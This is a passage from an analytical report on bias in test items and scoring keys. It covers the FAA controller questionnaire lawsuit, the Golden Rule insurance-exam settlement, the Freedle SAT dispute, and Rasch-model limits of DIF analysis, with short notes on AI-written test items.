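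Unequal assignment is harder to interpret here than in Louisiana because many systems legitimately vary the questions, for example by asking harder ones after good answers. The first question is the simplest to check. It comes before any answers, so its difficulty should differ between groups only by chance. For later questions, an auditor can compare candidates whose earlier answers were equally good and see whether group membership still predicts what they were asked next. The auditor should have those earlier answers regraded blind, because if the system marked one group too harshly, matching candidates on its scores would hide the bias.

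The developer can also make DIF analysis possible by giving every candidate a few of the same questions, or by drawing some at random from a shared bank. An auditor can test software more easily than a human examiner by running the same answers through it again with only the candidate's name changed. These checks all require the operator to keep complete logs and let outsiders see them, which most Louisiana registrars and the Mekh-mat did not do.

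## The US air traffic controller questionnaire of 2014

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hired air traffic controllers in 2014, it gave applicants the same 62 questions about their schooling, work and personality, and used a fixed scoring key to turn their answers into points. In Louisiana and Moscow, by contrast, officials chose each person's questions and judged the answers themselves. None of the FAA's questions had a correct answer, yet about nine in ten applicants failed. Graduates who had trained for the job sued, claiming that the FAA had designed the questionnaire to favour Black applicants, which the FAA denied. Any bias could have been entirely in the scoring key, so someone who read only the questions would not have seen it.

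### How the questionnaire came before the aptitude test

In 1991 the FAA began the Collegiate Training Initiative (CTI), a partnership with colleges that taught air traffic control. By 2008 the FAA was advertising some vacancies only to CTI graduates. Applicants for these needed their college's recommendation and a pass in a computerised aptitude test, the Air Traffic Selection and Training test (AT-SAT). The pass mark was 70, and a score of 85 or more counted as "well qualified", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2021), which takes its facts from the plaintiffs' complaint.

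From 2007 onward, the FAA's yearly internal reviews identified possible barriers for women and minorities. In 2012 a consulting firm, Outtz & Associates, found possible barriers at four of the seven decision points in the hiring process, including the AT-SAT and the panel of managers who chose among qualified applicants. A second firm, APTMetrics, blamed the complexity of the process and recommended the same minimum qualifications for everyone, as the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *While FAA Took Steps Intended to Improve Its Controller Hiring Process* (2017) recounts. According to the complaint, the FAA's barrier study found that Black applicants made up 5% of the CTI pool but an average of 34% of the other applicant pools.

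The FAA told the colleges about the new process on 30 December 2013, in a letter reproduced in FixFAA's *What is the FAA?*, a page on a website critical of the agency. CTI graduates would have to compete with the general public, and the FAA would no longer use its lists of past applicants. Everyone would fill in a biographical questionnaire with the application, and only those who passed it could take the cognitive part of the AT-SAT. The questionnaire replaced an AT-SAT section on past experience, but unlike that section, it came first and could eliminate an applicant on its own.

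Applicants took the questionnaire unsupervised, according to Midpage's summary of a related lawsuit, *Jorge Rojas v. FAA*. The questions included how many different sports they had played in high school and at what age they had first earned money. According to FixFAA, the FAA said that 28,000 people took the questionnaire and 2,800 passed.

### The points the plaintiffs allege

The complaint gives the points for four answers:

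| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Lowest high-school grade was in science | 15 |
| No job in the previous three years | 10 |
| Holds a pilot's certificate | 2 |
| Holds a control tower operator rating | 0 |

The plaintiffs say that no question was worth more than 15 points, and that earlier research had linked flying and tower qualifications to success in controller training. By their count, about 4,000 CTI graduates took the questionnaire and fewer than 14% passed. Andrew Brigida, the first plaintiff, failed the questionnaire after scoring 100% on the AT-SAT.

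The CTI pass rate looks less damning when compared with the overall figures. If it was just under 14%, about 550 CTI graduates passed, which leaves some 2,250 passes among the other 24,000 applicants, a lower rate of a little over 9%. The two sets of figures come from different sources, and the comparison doesn't show whether results differed by race, but it suggests that the key as a whole did not penalise people for having trained.

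The four answers do look badly scored, but odd point values are weaker evidence of intent than they seem, because a common and respectable way of building scoring keys can produce them unintentionally.

### Empirical keying

Psychologists use the term *biodata* for questions about a person's past. In *empirical keying*, an answer earns points because people who gave it turned out to do the job well, whether or not anyone can explain the connection. Dean and Broach (2012), in *Development, Validation, and Fairness of a Biographical Data Questionnaire*, used this method to build a scale for controllers at the FAA. They started with two older research questionnaires, one with 142 questions answered by 266 serving controllers and one with 145 questions answered by 482. They also had job ratings for these controllers, averaged over ten aspects of the work such as coordination and reacting to stress.

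1. They treated every answer option as a separate yes-or-no variable, which gave 710 options on the first questionnaire and 725 on the second.
2. For each option, they drew 1,000 random samples from the same controllers, with replacement, and calculated the correlation between choosing that option and the job rating in every sample. This resampling is called *bootstrapping*.
3. The average of the 1,000 correlations became the option's weight. An option that went with better ratings added to the score, and one that went with worse ratings reduced it.
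4. They ranked the questions by the combined size of their options' weights and kept the best 80. Longer versions had 100 and 120 questions.

Scores on the 80-question scale had a correlation of .59 with the job ratings, which is called the scale's *validity*. The AT-SAT's validity among the same controllers was .26. The AT-SAT alone accounted for 7% of the variation in the ratings, and adding the scale raised this to 35%.

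The .59 is probably too high. Dean and Broach calculated it from 260 controllers whose answers had also helped to set the weights. With more than 1,400 options and a few hundred people, some options will go with good ratings by accident, and the key then rewards those accidents. Suppose that k independent options have no real connection with performance, and that a key weights each one by its correlation in a sample of n people. In that same sample, the total score will still correlate with performance by about

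√(k / (n + k))

For 80 options this comes to .48 with 266 people and .38 with 482, even though the key would be useless for anyone else. The real scale had several options per question and kept the best questions from a larger set. Both would raise the figure, while overlap between the answers would lower it. Bootstrapping does not solve the problem, because every sample is drawn from the same people and repeats the chance patterns in their data.

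The scale probably contained some signal, since it also correlated .37 with the AT-SAT, which was not used to set the weights. Dean and Broach cite typical validities of .3 to .4 for biodata scales tested on new people, and recommend testing theirs on newly hired controllers.

An empirical key could therefore give 15 points for a poor science grade because, in some sample, the controllers who had been weakest in science happened to get good ratings. Someone could also have chosen that score on purpose.

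### Group differences at a strict pass mark

Dean and Broach looked for group differences by applying the key to 5,826 controllers hired between 1988 and 1992. The differences in average score ranged from -.08 to .37 standard deviations. Men and women scored almost the same. Black controllers scored .37 standard deviations below white controllers, half the .74 gap an earlier study had found on the AT-SAT.

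A gap of .37 sounds modest, but it matters more as the pass mark rises. If scores follow a normal curve and 10% of the white group pass, only about 5% of the Black group will. The actual results were similar:

| Who passes | Black pass rate ÷ white pass rate |
|---|---|
| Top score band (9% of all controllers) | .53 |
| Top 20% | .61 |
| Top 50% | .72 |
| Top two score bands (73%) | .80 |

Only 13 of the 253 Black controllers were in the top band, so the first ratio is imprecise. Still, the FAA's 2014 questionnaire passed only about one applicant in ten, and if it had worked like this scale, it would probably have put Black applicants at a disadvantage. The plaintiffs' theory can hold in practice only if the 2014 key worked quite differently from this scale.

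The 80-, 100- and 120-question versions had validities of .59, .62 and .63, so a developer could pick a key for the groups it favours and still predict almost equally well. Dean and Broach cite earlier work by Dean showing that biodata scales can be built to reduce racial gaps without much loss of validity. Many employers would see this as good practice, but a developer could use the same freedom to widen a gap with little change in validity.

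### Origin and validation of the 2014 questionnaire

The public evidence does not establish that the 2014 questionnaire descended from this scale. There is some reason to suspect a connection, because Dean and Broach had recommended developing the 80-question version as a possible selection tool only 14 months earlier, and the FAA called its new instrument the Biographical Questionnaire, the name of one of their two source questionnaires. But the new instrument had 62 questions, and the FAA retained APTMetrics to develop and validate a biographical assessment in 2014 and 2015, according to a second Midpage case summary. Dean and Broach's weights were also correlations multiplied by ten, so no answer could earn more than 10 points. If an answer on the FAA's questionnaire could earn 15, as alleged, the FAA was at least using a different point scale.

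Even if the 2014 questionnaire had been derived directly from the one in the 2012 study, the .59 would not have carried over. The controllers in that study answered for research, with no job at stake, while the applicants in 2014 had every reason to guess which answers the FAA wanted.

No validation study of the 2014 version is public, and the plaintiffs say that the FAA never validated it. For the next hiring round, in March 2015, the FAA revised the questionnaire after trying it on more than 1,700 certified controllers. Officials told the Inspector General's auditors that the revision was meant to improve the correlation between the questions and job performance. This was sensible, but the FAA should have done it before 28,000 people took the first version. The auditors did not assess the validity of either version.

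Jorge Rojas, who failed the 2015 version, requested the validation evidence under the Freedom of Information Act. The FAA found three summaries by APTMetrics, totaling nine pages, and withheld them as legal work product. In 2021 the full federal appeals court for the western states held that the exemption for internal government documents can cover outside consultants' documents, according to Justia's *Rojas v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2021). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Rojas v. Federal Aviation Administration*. In a separate 2019 case, the appeals court let the FAA keep its scoring rules and pass mark secret, according to the Department of Justice's *Rojas v. FAA*.

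### Brigida v. Department of Transportation

Brigida sued in December 2015. His side argues that the FAA disliked the racial make-up of the people its old process selected and introduced the questionnaire to change it. Mountain States Legal Foundation's *Reply Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2021), a brief by his lawyers, alleges that the FAA rushed the questionnaire into place when an association of Black FAA employees had influence in the agency. It also alleges that the FAA designed the questionnaire to reject 70% of applicants and that far more failed. The foundation's web page *Biographical Questions Forced Top ATC Candidates Out of FAA Hiring Pool* cites a 2013 FAA document containing a question about how much job performance could change for the sake of diversity goals. If the wording is accurate, somebody at the agency was at least weighing job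 performance against diversity.

The FAA denied wrongdoing. It said it wanted more efficient hiring and had to address the barriers that independent studies had found. It also argued that the AT-SAT was a poor screen because more than 95% of test takers passed. In its reply to the Inspector General, it called diversity an important factor but not the primary one, and said the AT-SAT was overexposed. It added that CTI graduates made up 58% of new hires in 2014–15, compared with 53% over the previous ten years.

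The FAA could have raised the AT-SAT's pass mark, so the high pass rate is not a strong argument against the test itself. But with a gap of .74 between Black and white test-takers, a higher pass mark would have excluded a much larger share of Black applicants than of white applicants. The questionnaire gave the FAA a way to reject thousands of people with what the 2012 evidence suggested would be a smaller racial gap. This reading fits both sides' accounts and leaves open whether the FAA biased the scoring key.

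On 1 February 2022 the judge allowed a class action. Her *Order* (Friedrich, 2022) limits the class to CTI graduates who were not African American, had passed the AT-SAT, failed the questionnaire in 2014 and never received an offer from the FAA. More than 1,000 people fit this description. The FAA had objected that the claims of bias were vague and that class members had answered individual questions differently. The judge replied that the case was about the FAA's intent, so it did not matter at that stage that some questions might not have hurt the class (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Oral Ruling*, 2022). Each group's results would have been central in a disparate-impact case, which is about effects regardless of intent. The FAA did offer evidence of the questionnaire's actual impact to show that it had not intended to discriminate.

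In July 2016, Congress barred the FAA from using the questionnaire on experienced controllers, eligible veterans and CTI graduates with a recommendation, and gave those who had failed it in 2014 a chance to reapply, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brigida v. United States Department of Transportation*. The FAA stopped using it for everyone else in 2018.

On 30 November 2026 the two sides told the court that they had reached a settlement and expected to sign it within seven days. After signing, they have 30 days to ask for preliminary approval, and the agreement takes effect only if the court approves it. They did not state the amount in the filing. *FAA Reaches $68.8 Million Settlement in DEI-Related Hiring Lawsuit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the New York Post obtained a draft agreement for $68.8 million. At least $57 million would go to more than 1,000 plaintiffs,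 and the draft would also forbid preferences by race, national origin, sex or religion in controller hiring. No court has ruled on whether the questionnaire was biased.

### Why ordinary DIF analysis fits badly

The usual DIF statistics only work for questions with a right answer, and these questions have none. An analyst could treat the points as partial credit and use a DIF method for items with several score levels, but two problems would remain.

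The total score is a poor matching criterion because it is calculated with the scoring key suspected of bias. Among people with the same total across the 62 questions, a group that gains points on some questions must lose the same number on the others. If every question favoured the same group by a similar amount, the analysis would therefore find almost nothing.

The second problem is deciding what a difference between groups would mean. If one group plays more school sports, its members will answer a question about sports differently, and their answers may be true. The question becomes unfair when the scoring key gives points for that difference without good reason, so the key is the part to examine.

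Strange questions are not good evidence of bias either. *Biographical Data (Biodata) Tests*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, warns that biodata items may not look job-related and can strike applicants as unfair or invasive. Yet they typically have less adverse impact on minorities than many other selection methods. The guidance advises asking about experiences under a person's control. One of the two questionnaires behind the 2012 scale went against this advice by asking about the family's economic position during childhood, which could easily stand in for race.

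### Auditing the scoring key

A better audit examines each answer option separately. For each one it needs the points, the share of each group that chose it, and its correlation with job performance. The first two account for the whole gap between the groups' average scores:

average gap = Σ points × (reference share − focal share)

The sum includes every option of every question. The correlation shows whether an option's contribution to the gap is justified. In the example below, the 15 points for science are the plaintiffs' figure, and everything else is invented.

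| Lowest grade in | Points | Reference share | Focal share | Part of the gap | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 15 | 40% | 20% | +3.0 | −.02 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 20% | 20% | 0 | −.06 |
| English | 5 | 20% | 30% | −0.5 | +.07 |
| Another subject | 0 | 20% | 30% | 0 | +.01 |

The reference group has an average advantage of 2.5 points on this question. The science option adds 3 points to that advantage, and the English option partly offsets them. In a sample of 1,700 controllers, the standard error of a correlation is about .024, so a correlation of −.02 is indistinguishable from zero. The option with the most points therefore has no detectable correlation with performance, yet the reference group chooses it twice as often. An auditor should flag that option even if nobody can find anything wrong with the question.

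The auditor should next rebuild the scoring key from the original answers and ratings. If the published method reproduces the 15 points, they came from the data, perhaps by chance, and testing the key on new people will show whether to keep them. If it doesn't, somebody changed them, and the auditor can ask who and why. The auditor should also examine the questions and keys that the developer rejected, because if the developer made a biased choice among equally valid keys, each weight will still look legitimate.

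Finally, the auditor can rescore everyone with the unsupported points removed and compare the groups' pass rates before and after. This matters because an average gap of 2.5 points could change very few results or many, depending on how many applicants are close to the pass mark.

The same table works for a questionnaire and scoring key written by a language model. A model can propose both in seconds without any performance data, in which case the last column is empty and nothing supports the points the key assigns.

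### What the data can and cannot support

The audit needs performance data for each group, and these are scarce. Only 23 of the 266 controllers in the smaller sample of the 2012 study were Black. A correlation calculated from 23 people has a margin of error of about ±.4, which is too wide to show whether an option predicts performance equally well for Black and white controllers. Detecting a correlation of .10 four times out of five takes about 780 people in each group. Only people who got the job have performance ratings, and the scoring key might reject applicants whose performance would have shown that the key was wrong.

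The ratings can be biased too. If supervisors underrate one group, empirical keying will reward answers typical of the other group, and those answers will pass the audit because they do predict the ratings. Objective performance measures, such as results in training or on simulated traffic, would be a useful check.

An analyst could have tested the 2014 questionnaire more simply by comparing pass rates for Black and other CTI graduates with similar AT-SAT scores, which many graduates already had. If Black graduates made up 5% of the 4,000, as in the earlier pool, there were about 200 of them, enough to estimate their pass rate to within about five percentage points and detect a large advantage. The AT-SAT might understate some groups' ability, but its scores didn't depend on the questionnaire's disputed key.

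Missing demographic data would have weakened even this comparison. Of the 1,124 controllers hired from the 2014 announcement, 454 (40%) had not stated their race or ethnicity. Officials told the Inspector General's auditors that a social media campaign had urged applicants not to disclose this information.

An audit of the points would not detect applicants who had obtained the answers in advance. AVweb's *Congressmen Want Controller Cheating Charges Investigated* reports that members of Congress asked the FAA to investigate an allegation that a senior official had given answers to selected candidates, particularly members of the association of Black employees. Coaching is especially effective on a questionnaire like this because anyone who knows the answers can pass without any skill. It would also distort the audit by making the coached group appear to choose the high-scoring options naturally.

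The FAA had a legitimate reason to keep the key secret from applicants, because they could have been coached on it. But the FAA could still have let an independent auditor, bound to confidentiality, check the points before using them to reject anyone.

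## The Golden Rule settlement and the dispute over the SAT

The FAA lawsuit was about what the agency intended. In two earlier disputes, over an insurance licensing exam and the SAT, nobody produced evidence that the test's makers meant to exclude anyone, so the argument was mostly about what the answers alone could prove. The insurance case ended in a rule based on raw differences between Black and white candidates' results, and ETS soon adopted DIF analysis for its other tests. The SAT dispute was about a pattern spread over many items, most of which had too little DIF to flag.

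### The suit over the Illinois insurance exam

Illinois began licensing insurance agents with an ETS exam in late 1975. The next year, the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed the exam sued ETS and the state's insurance director. They claimed the exam was biased against Black candidates and asked about matters a new agent did not need to know. *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* (Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt, 1989) gives the fullest account, but it is not neutral, because Shapiro, a psychologist, was the company's consultant and the other two were its lawyers.

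ETS did not record the race of Illinois candidates before the settlement, so the plaintiffs had to estimate pass rates by race from photographs on licence applications, a method ETS called unreliable. A trial court dismissed the case twice, but an appeals court revived it. According to Toch (1984), in *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit*, the appeals court held that people could sue ETS for discrimination if ETS knew its tests had a racially unequal effect and did nothing about it. The two sides settled in November 1984, before trial. ETS paid no damages and admitted no guilt.

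The settlement required ETS to publish results by race. In 1985, 83% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam. On the accident and health exam the figures were 74% and 41%.

It also changed how ETS chose questions. Within each content area, ETS had to sort them into two types:

- **Type I:** at least 40% of Black candidates, of white candidates and of all candidates answer correctly, and the Black and white rates differ by no more than 15 percentage points.
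- **Type II:** all other questions.

New tests had to use Type I questions first, starting with those that had the smallest difference in either direction, and could use Type II questions only when the Type I questions ran out.

A question broke these limits only if it missed them by a statistically significant margin. Shapiro and colleagues estimated that a question answered by 1,000 people, a tenth of them Black, could show a gap of about 20 points and still count as Type I. The allowance would be larger with fewer Black candidates. ETS's general counsel, Stanford von Mayrhauser, said that the "overwhelming majority" of the existing questions already met the standards, so the ranking mattered more than the thresholds.

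### What a raw difference leaves out

Von Mayrhauser called it "an unwarranted inferential leap" to conclude from a difference in performance that a test is biased. The worked examples in the first section support his point. Both items had a ten-point gap, but only one had DIF. The Golden Rule procedure would have classed both as Type I and ranked them equally.

It could also favour poor questions. In the example without DIF, 180 of 300 focal-group members are in the low band, compared with 100 of 300 reference-group members. The table shows three items for these groups. Within each band, both groups have the same success rate on each item, so none of the items has DIF.

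| Success rate in low / middle / high band | Reference group | Focal group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 60% / 65% | 60% | 57.5% | 2.5 points |
| 40% / 60% / 80% | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 20% / 60% / 100% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The item that the rule ranks first barely separates weak candidates from strong ones. The item it ranks last measures ability best and has the largest gap between groups.

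The rule's defenders replied that it was not a claim about bias. If two questions cover the same content at the same level of difficulty, Shapiro told Toch, there is "no plausible reason" to prefer the one with the larger gap. Critics also feared that the rule would distort the exam's coverage, but ETS applied it separately within 18 major content areas on the general part of the life exam, so it could not remove a topic from the exam. This is a good answer about coverage but a weaker one about quality, because two questions on the same topic can differ a great deal in how well they measure it.

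In practice, the rule seems to have done modest good and little harm. On the general part of the life exam, the average gap per question was about 10.7 points on the six older forms and 8.9 on the three new forms with published figures. The average correlation between a question and the total score fell only slightly, from about .46 to .45. But ETS kept its own minimum for that correlation and gave it priority over the new ranking, so these results do not show what strict use of the rule would have done.

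Black pass rates also rose significantly between 1985 and 1987, while white pass rates barely changed. Shapiro and colleagues compared candidates with similar schooling, using the same Mantel-Haenszel test that ETS was adopting for DIF. However, different people took the exam in the two years, and better preparation could explain some of the improvement.

Reporting by race continued after the seven-year agreement ended. The Illinois Department of Insurance's *2017 Candidate Performance Report* (2018) still lists scores by education and ethnicity. In 2009 an interest group found double-digit racial gaps in pass rates on state life insurance exams, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Group Criticizes Agent Licensing Programs* (2009). Like the 1985 figures, these gaps show only impact, meaning a difference in results between groups, which does not by itself show that the test items are biased.

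### ETS turns to matched comparisons

In January 1987 ETS's president, Gregory Anrig, wrote that he had "made a mistake" in approving the settlement. ETS had not foreseen that legislators in Wisconsin, Massachusetts and California would introduce bills to extend the procedure to other tests. Anrig also objected that the procedure treated differences between groups as mainly the result of bias.

The same year, ETS began to use DIF analysis on its insurance exams outside Illinois and on its tests for teachers. Holland and Thayer published their version of the Mantel-Haenszel method in 1988, and SAT questions have been screened for DIF since the late 1980s. Matching candidates on their total scores answered von Mayrhauser's objection, because a difference in ability between groups no longer made a question look biased.

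Shapiro and colleagues objected that the total score might itself be biased, and that ETS left the final decision to reviewers who would have to recognise bias by reading the question. Later experience supports the second objection. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* reports that at ACT, diverse panels examine the flagged questions and find a reason for bias in "practically none" of their reviews, though some of the flags are probably false alarms.

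### Freedle's pattern

DIF screening examines one item at a time, so it can miss a weak pattern across a whole test. In *Examining the Relationship Between Differential Item Functioning and Item Difficulty*, Kulick and Hu (1989) found that DIF was related to difficulty across nine administrations of the SAT. The finding attracted little public attention until Roy Freedle of ETS argued that it showed bias. In *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias*, Freedle (2003) reported that, among Black and white test-takers with the same total score, hard verbal questions tended to favour Black test-takers and easy ones tended to favour white test-takers.

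Freedle's explanation for why easy questions were more biased than hard ones, as Inside Higher Ed summarises it, was that easy questions use everyday words, which white students pick up by growing up around other white people. In his account, students are more likely to learn rare words through study, where the surrounding culture matters less.

Freedle proposed giving Black and other minority students a second score, the Revised SAT or R-SAT, based on the harder half of the verbal test. Each student's R-SAT would be the full-test score that white students with the same result on the hard half typically got. Freedle expected this to raise some individual scores by 200 to 300 points and to cut the average gap by a third, according to *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits* (Santelices and Wilson, 2015).

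### The criticisms

Dorans (2010), in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, accepts that DIF and difficulty are correlated. His main complaint is that Freedle calculated the share of people who answered a question correctly by dividing by the number who attempted it, which left out those who skipped it or ran out of time. If 40% of the whole group get a late question right but only half reach it, Freedle's method gives 80%. When groups skip questions at different rates, this can create a large difference where none exists. Dorans, who works at ETS, found that the advantage on the hard half shrank greatly once he counted everyone.

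The hard half is also less reliable. For Black test-takers, its reliability was .83, compared with .89 for the easy half. Dorans compares it to a high-jump contest with the bar at eight feet, where the school's jumpers would do no better than everyone else because nobody could clear it.

Other critics attributed the pattern to guessing. On a very hard multiple-choice question, weak students get some answers right by luck. A statistical model that ignores guessing predicts fewer right answers, so a lower-scoring group does better than predicted. *The interaction of ability differences and guessing when modeling DIF* (2015) demonstrated this with simulated data. When the groups differed greatly in ability, hard questions without any DIF appeared to favour the focal group and easy ones the reference group, as Freedle had found. This shows that guessing can produce the pattern under one kind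 of model, but not that it did so on the SAT. In 2012, Santelices and Wilson found the pattern with several other models and concluded that it was not an artefact of the method.

### The 2010 replication

Maria Veronica Santelices and Mark Wilson first tested Freedle's claim in 2010, using SATs from 1994 and 1999 taken by Californian students whose best language was English. According to Dorans, each sample had 700 to 900 Black test-takers and several thousand white ones. Santelices and Wilson concluded that the SAT's verbal questions did function differently for the two groups, and that the profession had dismissed Freedle too easily.

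Dorans replied that the four editions they wrote about contained only two sets of questions, because each year's two editions had the same questions with the sections in a different order. He then ran the analysis on everyone who took those tests, including more than 28,000 Black test-takers in each year. In the table, a negative correlation means that easier questions tended to disadvantage Black test-takers.

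| Test and sample | Measure of easiness | Correlation with DIF |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, one Californian sample | Share of all test-takers correct | −.41 |
| 1999, the other Californian sample | Share of all test-takers correct | −.14 |
| 1999, nationwide | Share of all test-takers correct | −.29 |
| 1999, nationwide | Share of Black test-takers correct | −.18 |
| 1994, nationwide | Share of Black test-takers correct | −.02 |

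The spread between −.41 and −.14 on identical questions shows how unstable the samples were. The replication had measured easiness among all test-takers, so the comparable figure in Dorans's results is −.29, not the nationwide −.18 he emphasises. The pattern therefore held on the 1999 test, but it hardly appears on the 1994 test.

The DIF involved was small. Dorans measured DIF as the difference between the share of Black test-takers who answered a question correctly and the share expected from white test-takers with the same scores. On the 1999 test, it ranged from −9 to +6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3. Of the 468 verbal questions used that year, 452 were A items, 15 were B items and one was a C item, which favoured Black test-takers.

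These figures give a rough estimate of how much rescoring could change scores. With a correlation of −.29 and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the harder half of the questions would favour Black test-takers by an average of about 0.7 percentage points each. Over 39 questions, that adds up to about a quarter of one right answer. Real DIF this small cannot justify raising anyone's score by 200 points.

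Santelices and Wilson later tested the R-SAT, using a corrected version of Freedle's method. In their sample, it raised the average verbal score of Black students from 382 to 407, compared with an average of 502 for white students. Part of this gain came from the method's use of regression to predict scores, which pulls low scores towards the white average even when no question has DIF. For students who went on to the University of California, the new score did not predict grades or graduation significantly better than the old one. Using it would also have done little to increase minority admissions.

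The pattern may also be specific to certain tests. In ACT's field trials, which combined several minority groups, science was the only subject in which easier questions clearly tended to favour white students. Nobody has established what causes the pattern on the SAT. An experiment like Curley and Schmitt's would help. Researchers could, for example, replace everyday words in easy questions with equally easy words that students learn at school, which should shrink the DIF if Freedle was right.

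### Rosner's argument about selection

Jay Rosner, a lawyer who runs the foundation of the test-preparation company The Princeton Review, was suspicious of how test makers select questions. He examined 276 scored questions from SATs given in 1998 and 2000 and found that white students had outperformed Black students on every one, according to Undark's *Born of Eugenics, Can Standardized Testing Escape Its Past?* He thought this result was statistically impossible without some kind of selection.

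Among 276 questions from tests like the 1999 verbal test that Dorans analysed, there could easily be none on which Black students did better than white students. On that test, white test-takers got 62% of the questions right on average and Black test-takers got 49%. His figures imply that the gap on individual questions had a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points, so a question on which Black students did better would be about three standard deviations from the average. The College Board, which owns the SAT, attributes the gap to unequal schooling.

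Rosner's explanation could still be right, because the questions on a finished test have already been selected. Test makers first try SAT questions in unscored sections and look for ones that high scorers tend to get right. Rosner argues that because high scorers are more often white, questions on which Black students do better look defective and never reach a scored section. This can happen without anyone intending it or even looking at race. The rejected questions could prove his case, but he had only limited data on them.

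Shapiro and colleagues had made a similar argument in 1989. They imagined a test with 80 fair questions and 20 that favour group A. The biased questions would correlate best with the total score, so the test maker would reuse them, and each new version would be more biased than the last.

### Testing the argument

A small model shows when this happens. The reference and focal groups are the same size, and half of all test-takers are strong and half weak. On a fair question, 70% of strong and 30% of weak test-takers succeed, whatever their group. A question that favors the reference group raises both success rates by 10 percentage points for that group and lowers them by 10 for the focal group. A question that favors the focal group does the reverse. Within each group, all three kinds of question separate strong from weak test-takers equally well.

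A test maker tries out one new question of each kind alongside an existing 100-question test and calculates each new question's correlation with the total score.

| Existing test | Strong members, reference / focal | New question leans to reference | New question is fair | New question leans to focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fair questions | 50% / 50% | .39 | .39 | .39 |
| 80 fair, 20 lean to reference | 50% / 50% | .41 | .39 | .37 |
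| 100 fair questions | 60% / 40% | .43 | .39 | .35 |
| 80 fair, 20 lean to reference | 60% / 40% | .45 | .39 | .33 |

The third row works as follows:

1. Strong and weak test-takers are each 0.2 away from the average success rate of 0.5, so any two fair questions have a covariance of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A new fair question has a covariance of 100 × 0.04 = 4 with the total.
2. The total has a variance of 100 × 0.25 + 9,900 × 0.04 = 421, or a standard deviation of about 20.5. A single question has a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation is 4 ÷ (0.5 × 20.5), or .39.
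3. For a question that leans to the reference group, each covariance grows by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004. The three factors are the lean, the effect of ability, and the correlation between group and ability. The total covariance becomes 4.4 and the correlation .43.

In the top row, the groups have equal scores and the method favors neither. The second row is Shapiro and colleagues' example, and they were right about the direction of the effect, though the advantage is small. The third row is more troubling because the existing test is perfectly fair and the groups differ in ability, perhaps because of their schooling, yet the method favors new questions that are biased towards the higher-scoring group. Any gap in total scores has this effect, whatever caused it.

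Real questions also vary in quality. Suppose that this gives their correlations a standard deviation of about .1, roughly the spread on the Illinois forms, and that the test maker keeps the half with the highest correlations. Under the third row's conditions, the test maker would keep about 65% of the questions that favor the reference group and 35% of those that favor the other group.

DIF screening would stop most of this, because a question that leans 10 points either way is classed as a C item (large DIF). A question that leans 4 points either way would still pass as an A item (negligible DIF). Selection would then keep about 56% of the questions that lean towards the reference group and 44% of those that lean the other way. The drift would be slower, and nobody would notice it in any single question.

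In ACT's field trials, English, reading and science questions that correlated more strongly with the total score were more likely to favour white students among test-takers with matching scores. That fits Rosner's argument, but the ACT study suggests an innocent explanation: a question that separates strong from weak students more sharply also magnifies any difference in ability between groups, and some of that difference may show up as differential item functioning (DIF).

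A test maker can remove most of the preference by calculating the correlation separately within each group and averaging the results. Under the conditions in the third row, the average correlations for the three kinds of question are then about .40, .38 and .38. An auditor who wants to find out whether past selection caused harm needs the trial results of the rejected questions, to check whether they favoured the focal group more often than the accepted ones did.

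### What this means for AI-written items

An AI pipeline can repeat this selection much faster if it learns from past decisions to accept or reject items, as Chen and colleagues' system and the filter in *Automated item evaluation* do. When those decisions rest partly on correlations with the total score, the new items can also favour the higher-scoring group. Removing race and sex from the training data would not help, because the selection never used them.

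The pipeline also fails to produce the evidence that Rosner lacked, which is data on how students answer rejected questions. A conventional test maker tries questions on students before rejecting them, but the pipeline's filter discards drafts before any student sees them. The developer should therefore keep every rejected draft and include a random sample of them in field trials with the accepted items. If the rejected items favor the focal group more often than the accepted ones do, the filter is biased, even if every accepted item is an A item.

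Using AI to draft questions also makes the sound part of the Golden Rule idea easier to apply. ETS had a limited pool of questions, and security breaches and changes in the law shrank it further. A developer with hundreds of candidates for each topic can first require that they measure the topic equally well within each group, and then choose those with the least DIF. This avoids selecting weak questions because their raw gaps are small, but it requires answers from real people in both groups.

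## A test in which many items lean the same way

In the SAT dispute, some items favoured one group and some the other, and the DIF was mostly too small to flag. Bias is harder to detect when nearly all of a test's items disadvantage the same group. This could easily happen when one language model writes the whole test. If the model phrases forty mathematics questions in the same wordy style, pupils who learned English late may find every question harder than equally able classmates do. DIF analysis would probably flag none of them, because it compares each item with the rest of the test, which has the same fault.

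### A shift in every item

The *Rasch model*, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, predicts the chance of a right answer from two numbers, the person's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

P(right) = e^(θ − b) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − b))

The natural logarithm of the odds of success is then θ − b, so someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. Ability and difficulty are both measured in *logits*, and making an item 0.4 logits harder lowers a 50% chance of success to about 40%.

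Now let every item be harder for the focal group by the same amount d. For a focal-group member, the log-odds on item i are

θ − (bᵢ + d) = (θ − d) − bᵢ

The left side describes a person of ability θ who faces biased items, and the right side describes a person of ability θ − d who faces fair ones. The two are equal for every person and every item, so they give every possible set of answers the same probability. Because nobody knows the focal group's true abilities in advance, no statistic calculated from the answers can distinguish a biased test from a less able group, however large the sample.

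It also follows that DIF analysis flags nothing, however large d is. Among people with s right answers on the whole test, the chance under the Rasch model that those answers fall on a particular set of s items is proportional to e^(−B), where B is the sum of the difficulties in that set. This chance does not depend on ability. Adding d to every difficulty multiplies e^(−B) by the same factor, e^(−sd), for every set of s items, so the chance does not depend on d either. Focal and reference members with the same total therefore have the same chance of answering each item correctly, and MH D-DIF is zero apart from sampling error.

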